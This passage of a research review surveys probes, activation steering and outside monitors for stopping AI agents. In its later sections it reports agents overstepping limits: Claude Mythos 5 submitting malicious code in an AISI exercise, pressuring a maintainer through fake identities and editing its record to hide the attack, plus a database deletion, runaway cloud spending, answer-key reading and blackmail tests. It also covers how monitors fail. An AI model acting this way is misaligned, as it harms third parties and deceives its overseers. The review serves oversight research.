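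Readiness to stop is the least tested of the three, because none of these steering experiments let a model choose between finishing a task, abandoning it and continuing despite a known downside. Ren and colleagues trained a probe to predict which conversations a model prefers but did not steer with it. Williams proposes steering with it while keeping the conversation fixed, to see whether the model ends the conversation. In the table's first situation, steering along a direction for wanting to leave should make the model use the exit tool without lowering its estimate of success.

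## Signals that can be read but not used to steer

Steering along a direction may have little effect even when a probe reads that direction well. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, found this in an agent selecting its next move. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine text grid. At each step, the model received the whole grid but none of its earlier moves, and generated a median of about 1,500 tokens of reasoning before selecting left, right, up or down.

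The team interrupted the reasoning at up to 80 points and made the model pick a move immediately, to track how its choice developed. The move it finally chose had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the final quarter. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through, with about 500 tokens of reasoning left. When the model announced its choice in the text, its preference had nearly always settled earlier.

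The team also trained a probe on the last twelve tokens before each interruption. It predicted how strongly the model's probabilities favoured one move, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Predictions based on the length of the reasoning had a correlation of 0.64.

The researchers then tried to change the choice by adding a direction associated with a particular move at those tokens. This produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of the same size. Replacing all the activations at the twelve tokens with those from a decision that favoured another move produced that move in 20.8% of cases.

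Changing the text had a much larger effect. The team added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was the correct move. The model switched to that move every time if the probability of its eventual move was still below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice only 9.6% of the time. The choice could therefore still be changed, but editing the activations mostly failed to change it.

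Okcu and colleagues note that they had no direction already known to steer this model, which would have served as a positive control. If that direction had failed too, the fault would lie with the method. For example, they might have pushed at the wrong layers, or twelve tokens might have been too few when the model could still draw on more than a thousand earlier ones. They conclude only that these edits did not control the move, not that the model ignores the information.

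The probe measured how decided the model was, while the steering direction was meant to change which move it chose. A closer test of a stop signal would steer the model towards being decided and measure whether it stopped reasoning sooner.

In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 4B for whether a gain or loss in a story was settled or still open, which affects how much people gamble afterwards. Steering towards "settled" raised the model's average wager by 7.2 Swiss francs, but steering equally strongly towards "open" raised it by 11.8. As a positive control, they asked the model directly which kind of story it was reading. Steering twice as strongly raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14.0% to 19.8%. Since steering barely changed the model's judgement of the property itself, the lack of a clear effect on wagers is weak evidence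 that the property doesn't affect them.

### Why a good probe can steer badly

Suppose one number in a model's activations is the stop signal plus the length of the text so far, and another is the length alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which leaves exactly the stop signal. Scaled to unit norm, this probe is the direction (0.71, −0.71), so steering along it also makes the model's record of the text length wrong. If texts are equally long on average in the two conditions, the difference-of-means direction is (1, 0), and steering along it doesn't change that record. This direction is a worse probe because variation in text length adds noise to its readings, but it may steer better, depending on how later layers use the two numbers.

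Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two kinds in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using truthfulness and sentiment. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally, so that no direction would do better just because it was applied more strongly. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the difference of means than those that worked best for probing.

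Two directions can differ in whether they steer a model even when both are computed as differences of means. The value axis that Jayabahu and Adeleke replicated was a slightly better probe than their halt vector, but only the halt vector changed how long the model thought.

The best layer for reading a signal can also differ from the best layer for steering with it. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that, across three multimodal models, the best layer for probing lay anywhere from 29% to 100% of the way through the network, while the best layer for steering was always between 48% and 74%. Information is often easy to read near the end of a network, but few layers remain after that point to process a change.

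Researchers cannot tell which features cause a model's behaviour by inspecting a probe. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a truthfulness probe into sparse autoencoder features and found that the features most closely aligned with the probe were not necessarily the ones the model used. Identifying the features the model used required removing features and observing the model's behaviour.

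A model that controls a robot arm provides an example close to a stop signal. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the model's activations to estimate how much of a task remained. The probe explained 95% of the variance. They then shifted the activations at an early layer as if the robot were 20% further through the task. Probes at later layers showed no change, and the robot's actions did not become more like those from later in the task.

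That probe's reading, however, hardly changed when the instruction named a different object, so it was probably based on the camera images and not the instruction. The probe was still useful for spotting when the robot had probably stalled, such as when half the expected time had passed but the reading showed 90% of the task remaining.

Steering can also appear to fail because researchers measure the wrong outcome. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) studied a small model that passes each token through the same layers four times. A probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. Part of this may reflect how hard the question was, but given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time.

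Steering along such directions did not improve the answers. Kirin compares the signal to a fuel gauge, since moving the needle doesn't fill the tank. But moving the needle does change when a driver who relies on the gauge stops for fuel. The lack of improvement therefore doesn't settle whether the model uses a stop signal, which has to be tested by measuring when the model stops.

### Recovering from steering

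Steering can also take effect and then lose much of its influence while researchers are still applying it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain various subjects while amplifying a feature for an unrelated topic. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B about calculating probabilities while amplifying a feature for body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and explained probability.

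This model restarted in 7.4% of its steered responses. In 3.8% of all steered responses, it restarted and its last attempt was better than its first. The figure for each of the four smaller models was below 1%. Without steering, the team saw no restarts in 7,892 responses.

A restart might mean that the model detects interference with its activations, or only that it detects off-topic text. To separate these explanations, the team gave the off-topic openings to the same model without steering. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. Its corrections also succeeded about 95% of the time, compared with about 50% under steering. Reading off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, so restarts can be explained without an internal check.

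Staying on topic after a correction is harder to explain. Under continued steering, responses scored 8.7 for relevance with no earlier text, and 30.4 after an on-topic passage as long as the model's correction. The text that followed the model's own corrections scored 54.5. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from an internal mechanism, or the model's own correction might keep later text on topic better than other on-topic text does.

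The team also found 26 features that respond differently to on-topic and off-topic answers. Setting them to zero reduced successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8% of responses, while zeroing similarly active random features did not reduce them. The 26 features therefore contribute to recovery, but they may do so by representing the topic of the text.

McKenzie and colleagues steered models towards irrelevant topics, not towards stopping. Their result still means that an operator who steers an agent to halt should not assume the effect will last, and would need to check that the agent has stopped.

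### Steering hidden reasoning

Some models do part of their reasoning without writing it down. The software feeds the model's activation vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. In *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning*, Huang and Qi (2026) compared a version of Llama-3.1-8B that reasons in text with one that takes five of these hidden steps. They steered each towards a particular stance in tasks on sentiment, politics and truthfulness.

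Probes could read the stance from the activations in both written and hidden reasoning, with AUROCs of at least 0.84. The strongest steering also moved the activations about equally far in both. It shifted the probabilities of words for the two sentiments by 5.20 percentage points in the intended direction with written reasoning, but by only 0.15 points with hidden reasoning. Across the three tasks, steering the hidden steps had 1% to 5% of the effect of steering written ones.

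Huang and Qi also measured whether reversing the push reversed its effect. They steered with strength λ in each direction and calculated

gain = |Δ(+λ) − Δ(−λ)| / 2λ,

where Δ is the change in the model's preference for one stance. An effect that is the same for both signs cancels out. In Walsh and Barkett's experiment, for example, half the difference between the two changes in wager is 2.3 francs, while the change common to both is 9.5 francs, so most of the effect had nothing to do with which way they pushed. The gain for hidden reasoning was 27 to 70 times smaller than for written reasoning.

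The model's word probabilities changed abruptly when it switched from hidden reasoning to text, so Huang and Qi suspect that steering loses its effect at that point. The two versions of the model also have different weights, which might contribute. In either case, a direction that controls stopping in a model that reasons in text may not control it in one that reasons silently.

### Effects carried on by the text

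When steering does work, the text can prolong its effects. In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) steered models through single neurons. One neuron made Llama-3.1-8B multiply numbers it was supposed to add, and another made Qwen3-4B answer English questions in Chinese. Ten random neurons from the same layer, tested at matched strengths, had neither effect.

After Liu stopped steering, the arithmetic model multiplied in only 8% to 33% of cases, but the language model continued in Chinese in at least 83%. The neuron might have put the model into a lasting internal state, or the model might have been continuing the Chinese text already in its context. To find out, Liu gave the unsteered model a Chinese opening. It continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts, compared with none of 12 after its usual opening, so the text is enough to explain why the effect persisted.

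Steering along a direction could shorten reasoning by changing what the model writes. If steering makes a model write "So the final answer is", that phrase will probably make it finish even if its estimate of the value of further work hasn't changed. An experimenter can test this by copying the steered text, including the phrase, into an unsteered run. If the unsteered model stops equally soon, the text explains the part of the effect that comes after the phrase.

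Liu's results also show why a fair test should try several steering strengths and check more than the next token. In the arithmetic case, a steering vector about a third as long as the activation changed the operation, while one about one and a half times as long made the output nonsense. Multiplication appeared only at the eighth token, so a test of the next token would have missed it.

### Adding and removing a direction

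Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to cause a behaviour. To test whether it is necessary, researchers remove it by changing each activation h to

h − (h · û)û,

where û is the direction scaled to a length of 1. This leaves the activation with no component along û.

The tests of adding and removing a direction can give different results if a behaviour has more than one cause. Suppose a model stops either because its work is finished or because the problem looks hopeless, and each reason has its own direction. Adding the "finished" direction makes the model stop, but the model can still give up on hopeless problems after researchers remove that direction.

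Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found such a disagreement in how models refuse requests. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction passed both tests. They also studied refusals of harmless requests by models instructed to refuse everything. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding directions for this kind of refusal could induce it, but removing as many as five did not reliably prevent it. In Qwen2.5-3B, removing several directions changed refusals but also made the text less coherent.

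Such damage makes a removal test hard to interpret, as when Xu and colleagues removed value neurons and the model could no longer do mathematics. A direction can also control something without being the model's only representation of it. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that adding a language direction reliably changed the language a model wrote in, but removing the direction did not completely erase the model's representation of which language to use.

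### Controls for a claimed stop signal

Anyone who claims to have found a stop signal should be able to report five controls:

- Steer with many random directions of equal size, at the same layers and tokens. The candidate should change stopping far more than they do, as the halt vector did against a single random direction.
- Push with both signs. One should make the model stop sooner and the other later. If both shorten the run, the push is probably just disturbing the model.
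- Remove the direction as well as adding it. The model should still be able to do the task, but its stopping should respond less to the cost and likely benefit of more work.
- Report accuracy alongside length, and compare it with the accuracy of runs cut equally short at random points. A direction that merely cuts runs short would do no better than those.
- Choose the direction, layer and strength on one set of tasks, then test them unchanged on others. For agents, the new tasks should include long runs with tools.

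## Ending failing agent runs early with probes

An operator can stop an agent without steering it, because the software that runs the agent can stop calling the model whatever the model's activations contain. Deciding when to stop only requires a signal of how the run is going, so a signal that fails to steer the agent may still be useful here.

*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, which ends a run when a probe predicts that it will fail. Predicted success is a better guide here than it was for the invented states A, B and C. In state A the model could stop and keep a good answer, but an agent that stops halfway through buying a product has nothing to hand in, so stopping is worth zero. If stopping were also worth zero in the three states, the net value of continuing would be 0.86 in A, 0.60 in B and −0.08 in C. A cut-off on the chance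 of success would then separate C from A and B, although it could still lead to wrong decisions if some runs had much more work left than others.

### Six gates in a row

In each round, the agent takes one action and reads the result. Ruan and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the last token of each action, at one layer. For each of the first six rounds, they trained a linear probe to predict whether a run would fail, using the runs still going at that round. If a probe's score exceeds the threshold for its round, the software ends the run.

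The main danger is ending a run that would have succeeded. The operator chooses a target for recall, which Ruan and colleagues define as the share of successful runs that pass every gate. Each gate also has its own budget, such as passing at least 95% of the successful runs that reach it. The researchers used separate calibration runs to set each gate's threshold as low as they could while remaining 95% confident that the gate met its budget. A gate with a 95% budget needs at least 59 successful calibration runs, and with fewer it ends no runs.

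Overall recall depends on how much the gates' rejections overlap, not only on each gate's budget. If two gates each reject two of 100 runs that would have succeeded, 98 survive when the gates reject the same two and 96 when they reject different ones. Assuming no overlap would make six gates far too cautious, so the researchers measured the overlap by simulation. They gave each gate one of six budgets, from 85% to 100%, and tried all 46,656 combinations on another set of runs. They chose the combination that saved the most tokens among those with recall at least two percentage points above the target. If no combination qualified, the system would end no runs early.

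They tested the system in TextCraft, where an agent makes an item by following recipes, and in WebShop, where it finds and buys a product that matches a request. Three models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters each produced 800 runs per environment, from 100 tasks in TextCraft and 200 in WebShop. The probes scored only runs from tasks that were not in their training data. The table gives average savings over 20 random splits of the data.

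| Environment and model | Six gates, 90% recall | Six gates, 95% recall | Best single gate, 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 45.0% | 40.1% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 26.8% | 29.9% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 17.2% | 22.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 41.5% | 8.3% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 20.6% | 19.2% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 13.6% | 2.8% |

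At 90% recall, the system stops one in ten of the runs that would have succeeded. In the best pairing, it uses 39.8% of the tokens that full runs would use, which yields 2.3 times as many successes per token. In the weakest pairing, the ratio is 1.2. Average recall was within 2.4 percentage points of the target in every pairing, although single splits missed by more.

Several gates help because probes become reliable at different times. An early gate can save most of a run, but in WebShop the probe for Llama-3.2-3B was close to chance in the first two rounds. For that model, the search can leave the first gates open and rely on later ones.

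### What a guarantee costs

An operator may want a guarantee on recall before deploying the system. Ruan and colleagues provide one by fixing all the thresholds and then testing them on new runs. If the gates truly pass a share ρ of successful runs, the chance that n independent successes all pass is ρⁿ. Even a perfect result therefore cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, any ρ for which ρⁿ is at least 0.05. The highest recall that n successes can guarantee is

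0.05^(1/n).

With 114 successes, the formula gives 0.974. A guarantee of 0.98 requires 149 successes and one of 0.99 requires 299, however good the probe is. The formula also assumes that runs are independent. Eight attempts at one task tend to have similar outcomes, so they provide less evidence than attempts at eight different tasks.

The training runs also use compute. If the 800 full runs were the only overhead, savings of 60.2% would offset them after about 1,330 further runs, and savings of 24.7% after about 3,240. Ruan and colleagues applied the gates to recorded runs and counted only generated tokens, so the effect on running time and cost in dollars is unknown.

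The stress test used ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores in which success is rarer. Qwen-2.5-7B succeeded in 250 of 477 runs. With a recall target of 95%, the system saved 10.7% of tokens at an average recall of 94.3%. Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in only 106 runs, too few to justify aggressive thresholds, so savings fell to 2.4%, while recall was 97.4%. When evidence is limited, the system lets runs continue. This protects successful runs, but an operator who mainly fears a runaway agent might prefer to stop runs in that situation.

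### Failing runs or hard tasks

Ruan and colleagues compared their probes with a behavioural monitor that used the probabilities of the action's tokens, the length of the text and the number of error messages so far. In the first round, this monitor did barely better than guessing, while the probe for Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft already had an AUROC of 0.86. The monitor became useful around the third or fourth round, when over a third of the runs had finished. For Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, at 95% recall, the probe saved 41.6% of tokens and the monitor 9.9%. Adding the behavioural measures to the probe's inputs did not improve the probe.

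None of those measures describes the task, but the activations can contain a good deal of information about it. The probe's early lead might come from recognising hard tasks rather than runs that have gone wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. In its example, an agent solves one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that gives every attempt at the first task the same low risk and every attempt at the second the same high risk scores an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Within either task it scores 0.5, because it gives all ten attempts the same risk.

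They then trained linear probes on two larger open models that had attempted the same 500 software tasks ten times each. The probes read the activations after one, three, five and ten turns. When the researchers compared only runs of the same task, the average AUROC was 0.513 for one model and 0.509 for the other. For the first model, they had enough data to rule out a score of about 0.55 or more.

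Recognising a hard task is still useful because giving up on it saves tokens. But an operator could recognise it before the run starts, and trying again is unlikely to help. In simulations with recorded runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues spent a fixed token budget on the tasks that looked most likely to succeed relative to the tokens they would use. Adding a monitor that ended runs early increased the number of tasks solved only if the monitor's AUROC within a task was at least 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget.

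These results do not refute the savings in TextCraft and WebShop, which came from smaller models and shorter runs. In a comparison of 17 models, behaviour predicted failure among runs of the same task far better for the weakest model (0.83) than for the two strongest (0.49 and 0.44). Prediction also improved as runs went on, and a sixth gate comes late in a WebShop run, which lasts at most ten rounds. Ruan and colleagues ran every task four or eight times, so they could compare runs of the same task. However, their published scores pool different tasks, so it is unclear how much their probes detect about the run itself.

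Other signals also appear late in a run. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that measures of an agent's uncertainty clearly separated successful from failed runs only near the end. How early a failure can be predicted also depends on the task. A predictor in *Divergent Paths* (2026) saved 20% of the steps on one tool-use benchmark and 16% on another, but its accuracy was close to chance on AgentClinic, a benchmark of simulated medical cases.

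### Measuring the value of going on

Whether a run eventually failed is a crude label for its earlier steps, because the same agent might have succeeded if it had continued from one of those steps again. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured the chance of success directly in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They restored a software project to its state at various steps of a failed run, let the agent continue from each step many times, and counted how often it succeeded.

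Task difficulty dominates pooled scores because many tasks have the same outcome on every run. Qwen3.6-27B attempted 150 tasks eight times each. It always solved 77 of them and never solved 28, so on 70% of the tasks there was no difference in outcome between runs to predict.

For 30 failed runs on the less predictable tasks, the researchers found a step, the seventh on average, at which restarting looked better than continuing. The agent succeeded in 26% of continuations from that step, and in 39% of fresh starts with the same number of steps left. A probe trained on final outcomes would have learned to classify all 30 runs as failures, even though some continuations succeeded.

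The comparison also includes the value of starting again, which a failure probe leaves out. Continuing was worth 0.26 and starting again 0.39, so even a perfect estimate of the first value would not be enough to decide whether to restart. The method needs about 331 continuations for each run, far too many for routine monitoring, but researchers could use it to test whether a probe tracks the value of continuing or only the difficulty of the task.

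### Monitors that read text

A monitor can also work without activations. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains separate models of seven to eight billion parameters to predict failure from the text of an agent's last three actions and their results. The monitor first checks the run at step 5, then every three steps. Because it reads only text, it can monitor closed models, and the paper tests it on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

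On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, StopLoss lowered Luna's cost per solved task by 4.5% and kept 99.0% of its successful runs, but ended only 6 of the 119 failing runs. On the more expensive SWE-bench Pro, the cost per solved task fell by 24.2% for Luna and 30.6% for Sonnet. With a different base model for the monitor, Sonnet's cost per solved task fell by 48.1%.

StopLoss achieved its saving for Luna on SWE-bench Pro but ended 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded (27.8%). Liang and colleagues had set the threshold to lose at most 5%, but they had calibrated it on other tasks. Successful runs also tend to be longer on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, so there are more checks and more chances of a false alarm. Ruan and colleagues' threshold search accounts for repeated checks, but it would also need new data for new tasks.

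Liang and colleagues also derive when ending runs early lowers the cost per solved task. Let g be the share of the agent's cost that it avoids, m the cost of monitoring as a share of the agent's cost, and r the share of successful runs lost. The system pays for itself if

g > m + r.

Claude Opus 5, prompted to judge the same text, had the best AUROC in the study, 0.75 on Sonnet's SWE-bench Verified runs. Stopping runs on its warnings saved 16.0% of the agent's cost, but the checks added 44.9%, so each solved task cost 34.7% more. StopLoss had an AUROC of only 0.56 on those runs, but its checks are so cheap that the cost per solved task hardly changed.

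### Starting again

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) combines early stopping with a second attempt. Its 0.6-billion-parameter monitor reads the text of the task and the agent's last eight steps. It raises no alarms in the first 20 steps. Part of its training compares successful and failed runs of the same task at similar stages, which should help it detect more than the task's difficulty.

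When its threshold was set to stop about 5% of successful runs early, the monitor saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens across four models. On Qwen3.6-27B it saved 20.4%, compared with 11.4% for a rule that used only the number of steps.

For restarts, the researchers accepted false alarms on about 25% of successful runs. Qwen3.6-27B solved 66.6% of the tasks without the system and 66.8% when it restarted from nothing after each alarm. It solved 71.8% when the new run could inspect the old run's edits, with the option to apply them. The old edits helped rescue failed attempts and limited the damage from false alarms. However, this version used 43.8% more tokens than a single attempt, while restarting from nothing used only 18.2% more, so some of the difference may come from the extra work.

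Other responses to an alarm can do more harm than good. In *The Intervention Paradox* (2026), Vasudev, Russak and colleagues tested a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 that either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of questions that require several sources, the success rate of one model, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64.0% to 38.5% at best. If p is the share of runs that would fail, r the share of those that the response rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it ruins, then the success rate rises only when

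p > d / (r + d).

In a pilot on ALFWorld, intervening rescued about 12% of the runs that would have failed (r) and disrupted about 56% of those that would have succeeded (d). Intervening could therefore raise the success rate only if more than 82% of runs would fail without it (p). That failure rate was 89%, and intervening did raise success slightly. Ending a run without a restart rescues nothing, so r is zero and the condition can't hold. Early stopping can save money, but it can't make a single attempt more likely to succeed.

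### Acting sooner

StreamStop, the system in *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, stops only the reasoning before each action, and the run then continues. A separate model with 1.7 billion parameters reads the agent's reasoning, and a small network trained on that model's activations determines when the reasoning should stop. StreamStop therefore needs the agent's text but not its activations.

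In WebShop, StreamStop cut Qwen3.8-27B's reasoning tokens by 42%, while the model's success rate went from 43.0% to 42.8%. A fixed limit that used about as many tokens as StreamStop gave a success rate of 39.0%. StreamStop had no such advantage in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, where it reached 49.2% with about 21,700 tokens per run and a fixed limit reached 50.1% with about 12,600.

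StreamStop aims to preserve the action that full reasoning would produce, so an agent that would repeat a useless command two hundred times should still do so, but with less reasoning before each attempt.

### Whether the agent uses the forecast

In all of these systems, a program outside the agent decides whether to end the run. Ruan and colleagues' probes show that an agent's failure can be predicted from its activations, at least across tasks. The program could use that prediction just as well if the agent's later layers ignored the information behind it. The team did not alter the activations or test whether the probe predicted when an agent would give up by itself. The monitors that read text make similar predictions without access to the activations, so being able to predict failure is weak evidence about how the agent itself decides whether to continue.

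The forecast is also about failure alone, so it would give no warning of a harmful run that is succeeding.

An experimenter could test whether the agent uses the forecast by giving it an action that ends the run for a small, certain reward. If the agent uses the forecast, it should choose that action more often when the probe predicts failure, comparing attempts at the same task. Steering it towards predicted failure should make it quit sooner than a random push of the same size, and a larger reward should make it quit at a lower predicted risk of failure. If the agent never quits, or quits equally often whatever the probe predicts, the forecast is useful to the operator but has no visible effect on the agent's decision to stop.

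## Whether an internal signal could halt a runaway agent

An operator may want an agent to stop because it is stuck in a loop, adding needless work to a finished task, or making good progress by means the operator would forbid. In each case, the operator would consider the net value of continuing negative, but the agent's activations would probably differ.

| Runaway | Expected success | Finishing signal |
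|---|---|---|
| Futile loop | low, unless the agent overestimates its chances | low |
| Needless work | high | high |
| Forbidden but effective work | high | low |

Forbidden but effective work produces the same pattern as ordinary work that is going well, so neither signal would give a warning.

### A futile loop

A financial-services company used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounts and let it read and change the billing databases directly. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, recounts the case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google Cloud's security firm, Mandiant. The agent malfunctioned without any interference from an attacker. It came across a corrupted empty value, the tool it called to format the record failed, and it tried over and over to force a correction. In less than an hour it made more than 15,000 expensive requests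 to other software, ran up a bill of about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

Each request cost about $3.33. Suppose that correcting the record was worth $100 and that the agent began with no idea how likely an attempt was to work, so that every success rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally probable. After n failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is then 1/(n + 2), and the net value of trying again is

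100/(n + 2) − 3.33.

This value reaches zero after 28 failures, when the agent has spent $93. The chance of success only falls with each failure, so looking one step ahead is enough to decide when to stop. An agent that acted on this value would have stopped within seconds.

A probe for expected success might have flagged the accounting agent, but only if the agent's activations reflected how poor its prospects were. A model can persist because it keeps overestimating its chances. Training the probe on how runs actually ended could partly correct for this, and the six-gate system of Ruan and colleagues saved up to 60% of tokens this way on short tasks. But a program that counts consecutive failures of the same tool would also have flagged the agent, without access to its activations.

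### Work after the task is done

An agent might fix a bug, pass every test and then start rewriting files that already worked. Its expected success would be high throughout, so a signal that the work is finished is a better candidate for halting it. Reasoning models provide some evidence for such a signal. Qwen3-8B's activations indicated that a problem was solved long before the model stopped. The halt vector shortened another model's thinking, although it may represent being late in the reasoning rather than being finished.

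The end of an agent's task is harder to define than the end of a mathematics problem. In *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, Wiggers mentions an agent that set up $6,531 worth of oversized computing infrastructure in 24 hours. If the agent considered the extra capacity part of its job, even an accurate finishing signal would have stayed low, because the task as the agent understood it was unfinished.

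These finishing directions were derived from single questions, not from long runs with tools. One experiment would give an agent a program that passes all its tests and vary only the request. If the operator asked only for working code, the agent has finished, but if the operator also asked for documentation, it has not. A finishing signal should be high in the first case and low in the second, although the files and the length of the run are the same.

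### Forbidden but effective work

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, saw agents pursue a goal by forbidden means. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI gave them internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

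In the most serious run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered taking on a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

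AISI identified unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) treats the episode partly as a failure of alignment, defining alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits.

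An agent that has found a workable but forbidden route may be right to expect success. Suppose it has a 60% chance of a success worth 1, the remaining work costs 0.10 and stopping now is worth nothing. The net value of continuing is then +0.50 for the task alone. The operator would also subtract the expected harm:

operator's net value = task's net value − expected harm

If the expected harm is 5, the operator's net value is −4.50, but a perfect signal of the task's net value would still favour continuing. To catch this agent, a monitor needs information about harm or about what the operator permits.

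A drop in expected success might give a brief warning before the forbidden work begins. AISI reports that an error in the instructions led some agents to believe wrongly that they could not solve the task without exceeding its scope. Jhaveri and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Gemma 3 27B, which read the answer key more often after they repeatedly rejected its answers. A signal of the current approach's chance of success should fall when the agent believes it is stuck and recover once it finds another way, so a monitor for low expected success might raise an alarm before an attack but not during it. Even the early warning would be unreliable, because some of AISI's agents exceeded the scope although they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended.

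### What a permission signal would have to detect

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the AISI team replayed the incident with simulated tools to see what would make Mythos 5 stop. Each replay began at the point where the agent was about to submit the malicious code, with the summary of earlier work that it relied on. The team added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, then let the agent continue for up to 50 turns. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm a real person and whether an attack was within the scope of the task.

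After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it kept attacking in every sample. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in just three models, all made by Anthropic.

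Mythos 5 could therefore judge the attack correctly once it had enough evidence and someone asked. Its activations might contain that judgement during the attack without it affecting the agent's actions, or the model might form the judgement only when asked. A probe could help in the first case but would have nothing to detect in the second. To tell these apart, researchers could record activations during replays with different numbers of additions. If a harm probe's readings rose as the evidence grew while the attack rate stayed the same, the judgement would be present during the attack without controlling what the agent did.

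Asking the agent directly would not have been a reliable safeguard in the original run. Without the additions, Mythos 5 often said that the maintainer was simulated, for reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues consider invalid. For example, it noticed a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file.

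A probe for whether the model believes its action is forbidden could fail for the same reason, since attackers can manipulate that belief too. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Mandiant's staff convinced a company's assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise. The assistant then copied sensitive code to an account the testers controlled.

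It may be safer to detect the kind of action, such as deceiving a person or hiding a harmful function in code, and have an outside program check it against a list of what the operator has allowed. The program would need the list because an authorised security test can involve the same actions as an attack.

### One company's attempt to detect harmful actions

Zenity Labs' *Agents can do destructive actions unprompted* reports three attempts to detect bad behaviour from activations before it occurs. Zenity sells security for AI agents and argues in the post that customers need a vendor who knows their agents well. The post opens with real incidents, including one in which an agent deleted a company's whole database while trying to fix a login credentials problem. The experiments tested harmful advice and blackmail, not deletions.

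In the first experiment, the team subtracted the activations of a normal model from those of a version trained to misbehave. The resulting direction told the two models apart perfectly on prompts like those used to build it, but it did not predict what a model was about to do. It did not respond when the normal model gave harmful advice or misbehaved under pressure in a simulated task.

The second experiment used 500 harmful answers to medical, legal and security questions. Zenity gave a model the opening of each answer and trained a probe to predict whether the model would continue the harmful advice or correct itself. The probe had an AUROC of 0.80 and was right about five percentage points more often than always predicting a correction. When the team trained the probe on one subject and tested it on another, it had no predictive value in five of the six combinations. The same activations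 identified the subject almost perfectly, so the probe may have relied partly on the subject.

In the third experiment, Zenity put a model in charge of a company's email. The model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. Activity along a direction for desperation rose at that point, and steering along it raised the rate of blackmail from about 5% to 20%. But a random direction of the same size raised the rate to about 17%. Directions for unrelated subjects such as cats and geography also raised it, so most of the effect seems to have come from disturbing the model.

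Zenity also compared two transcripts that were identical for 12,704 tokens and then diverged when different messages arrived. The activations were the same before the split, which the team treats as evidence against using the emotion readings for prediction. This comparison is uninformative, because no monitor could predict an outside message before it arrived. A fairer test would let the model continue many times from each of many points and check whether the probe's readings were higher at points where the model went on to misbehave more often.

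### Raising an alarm

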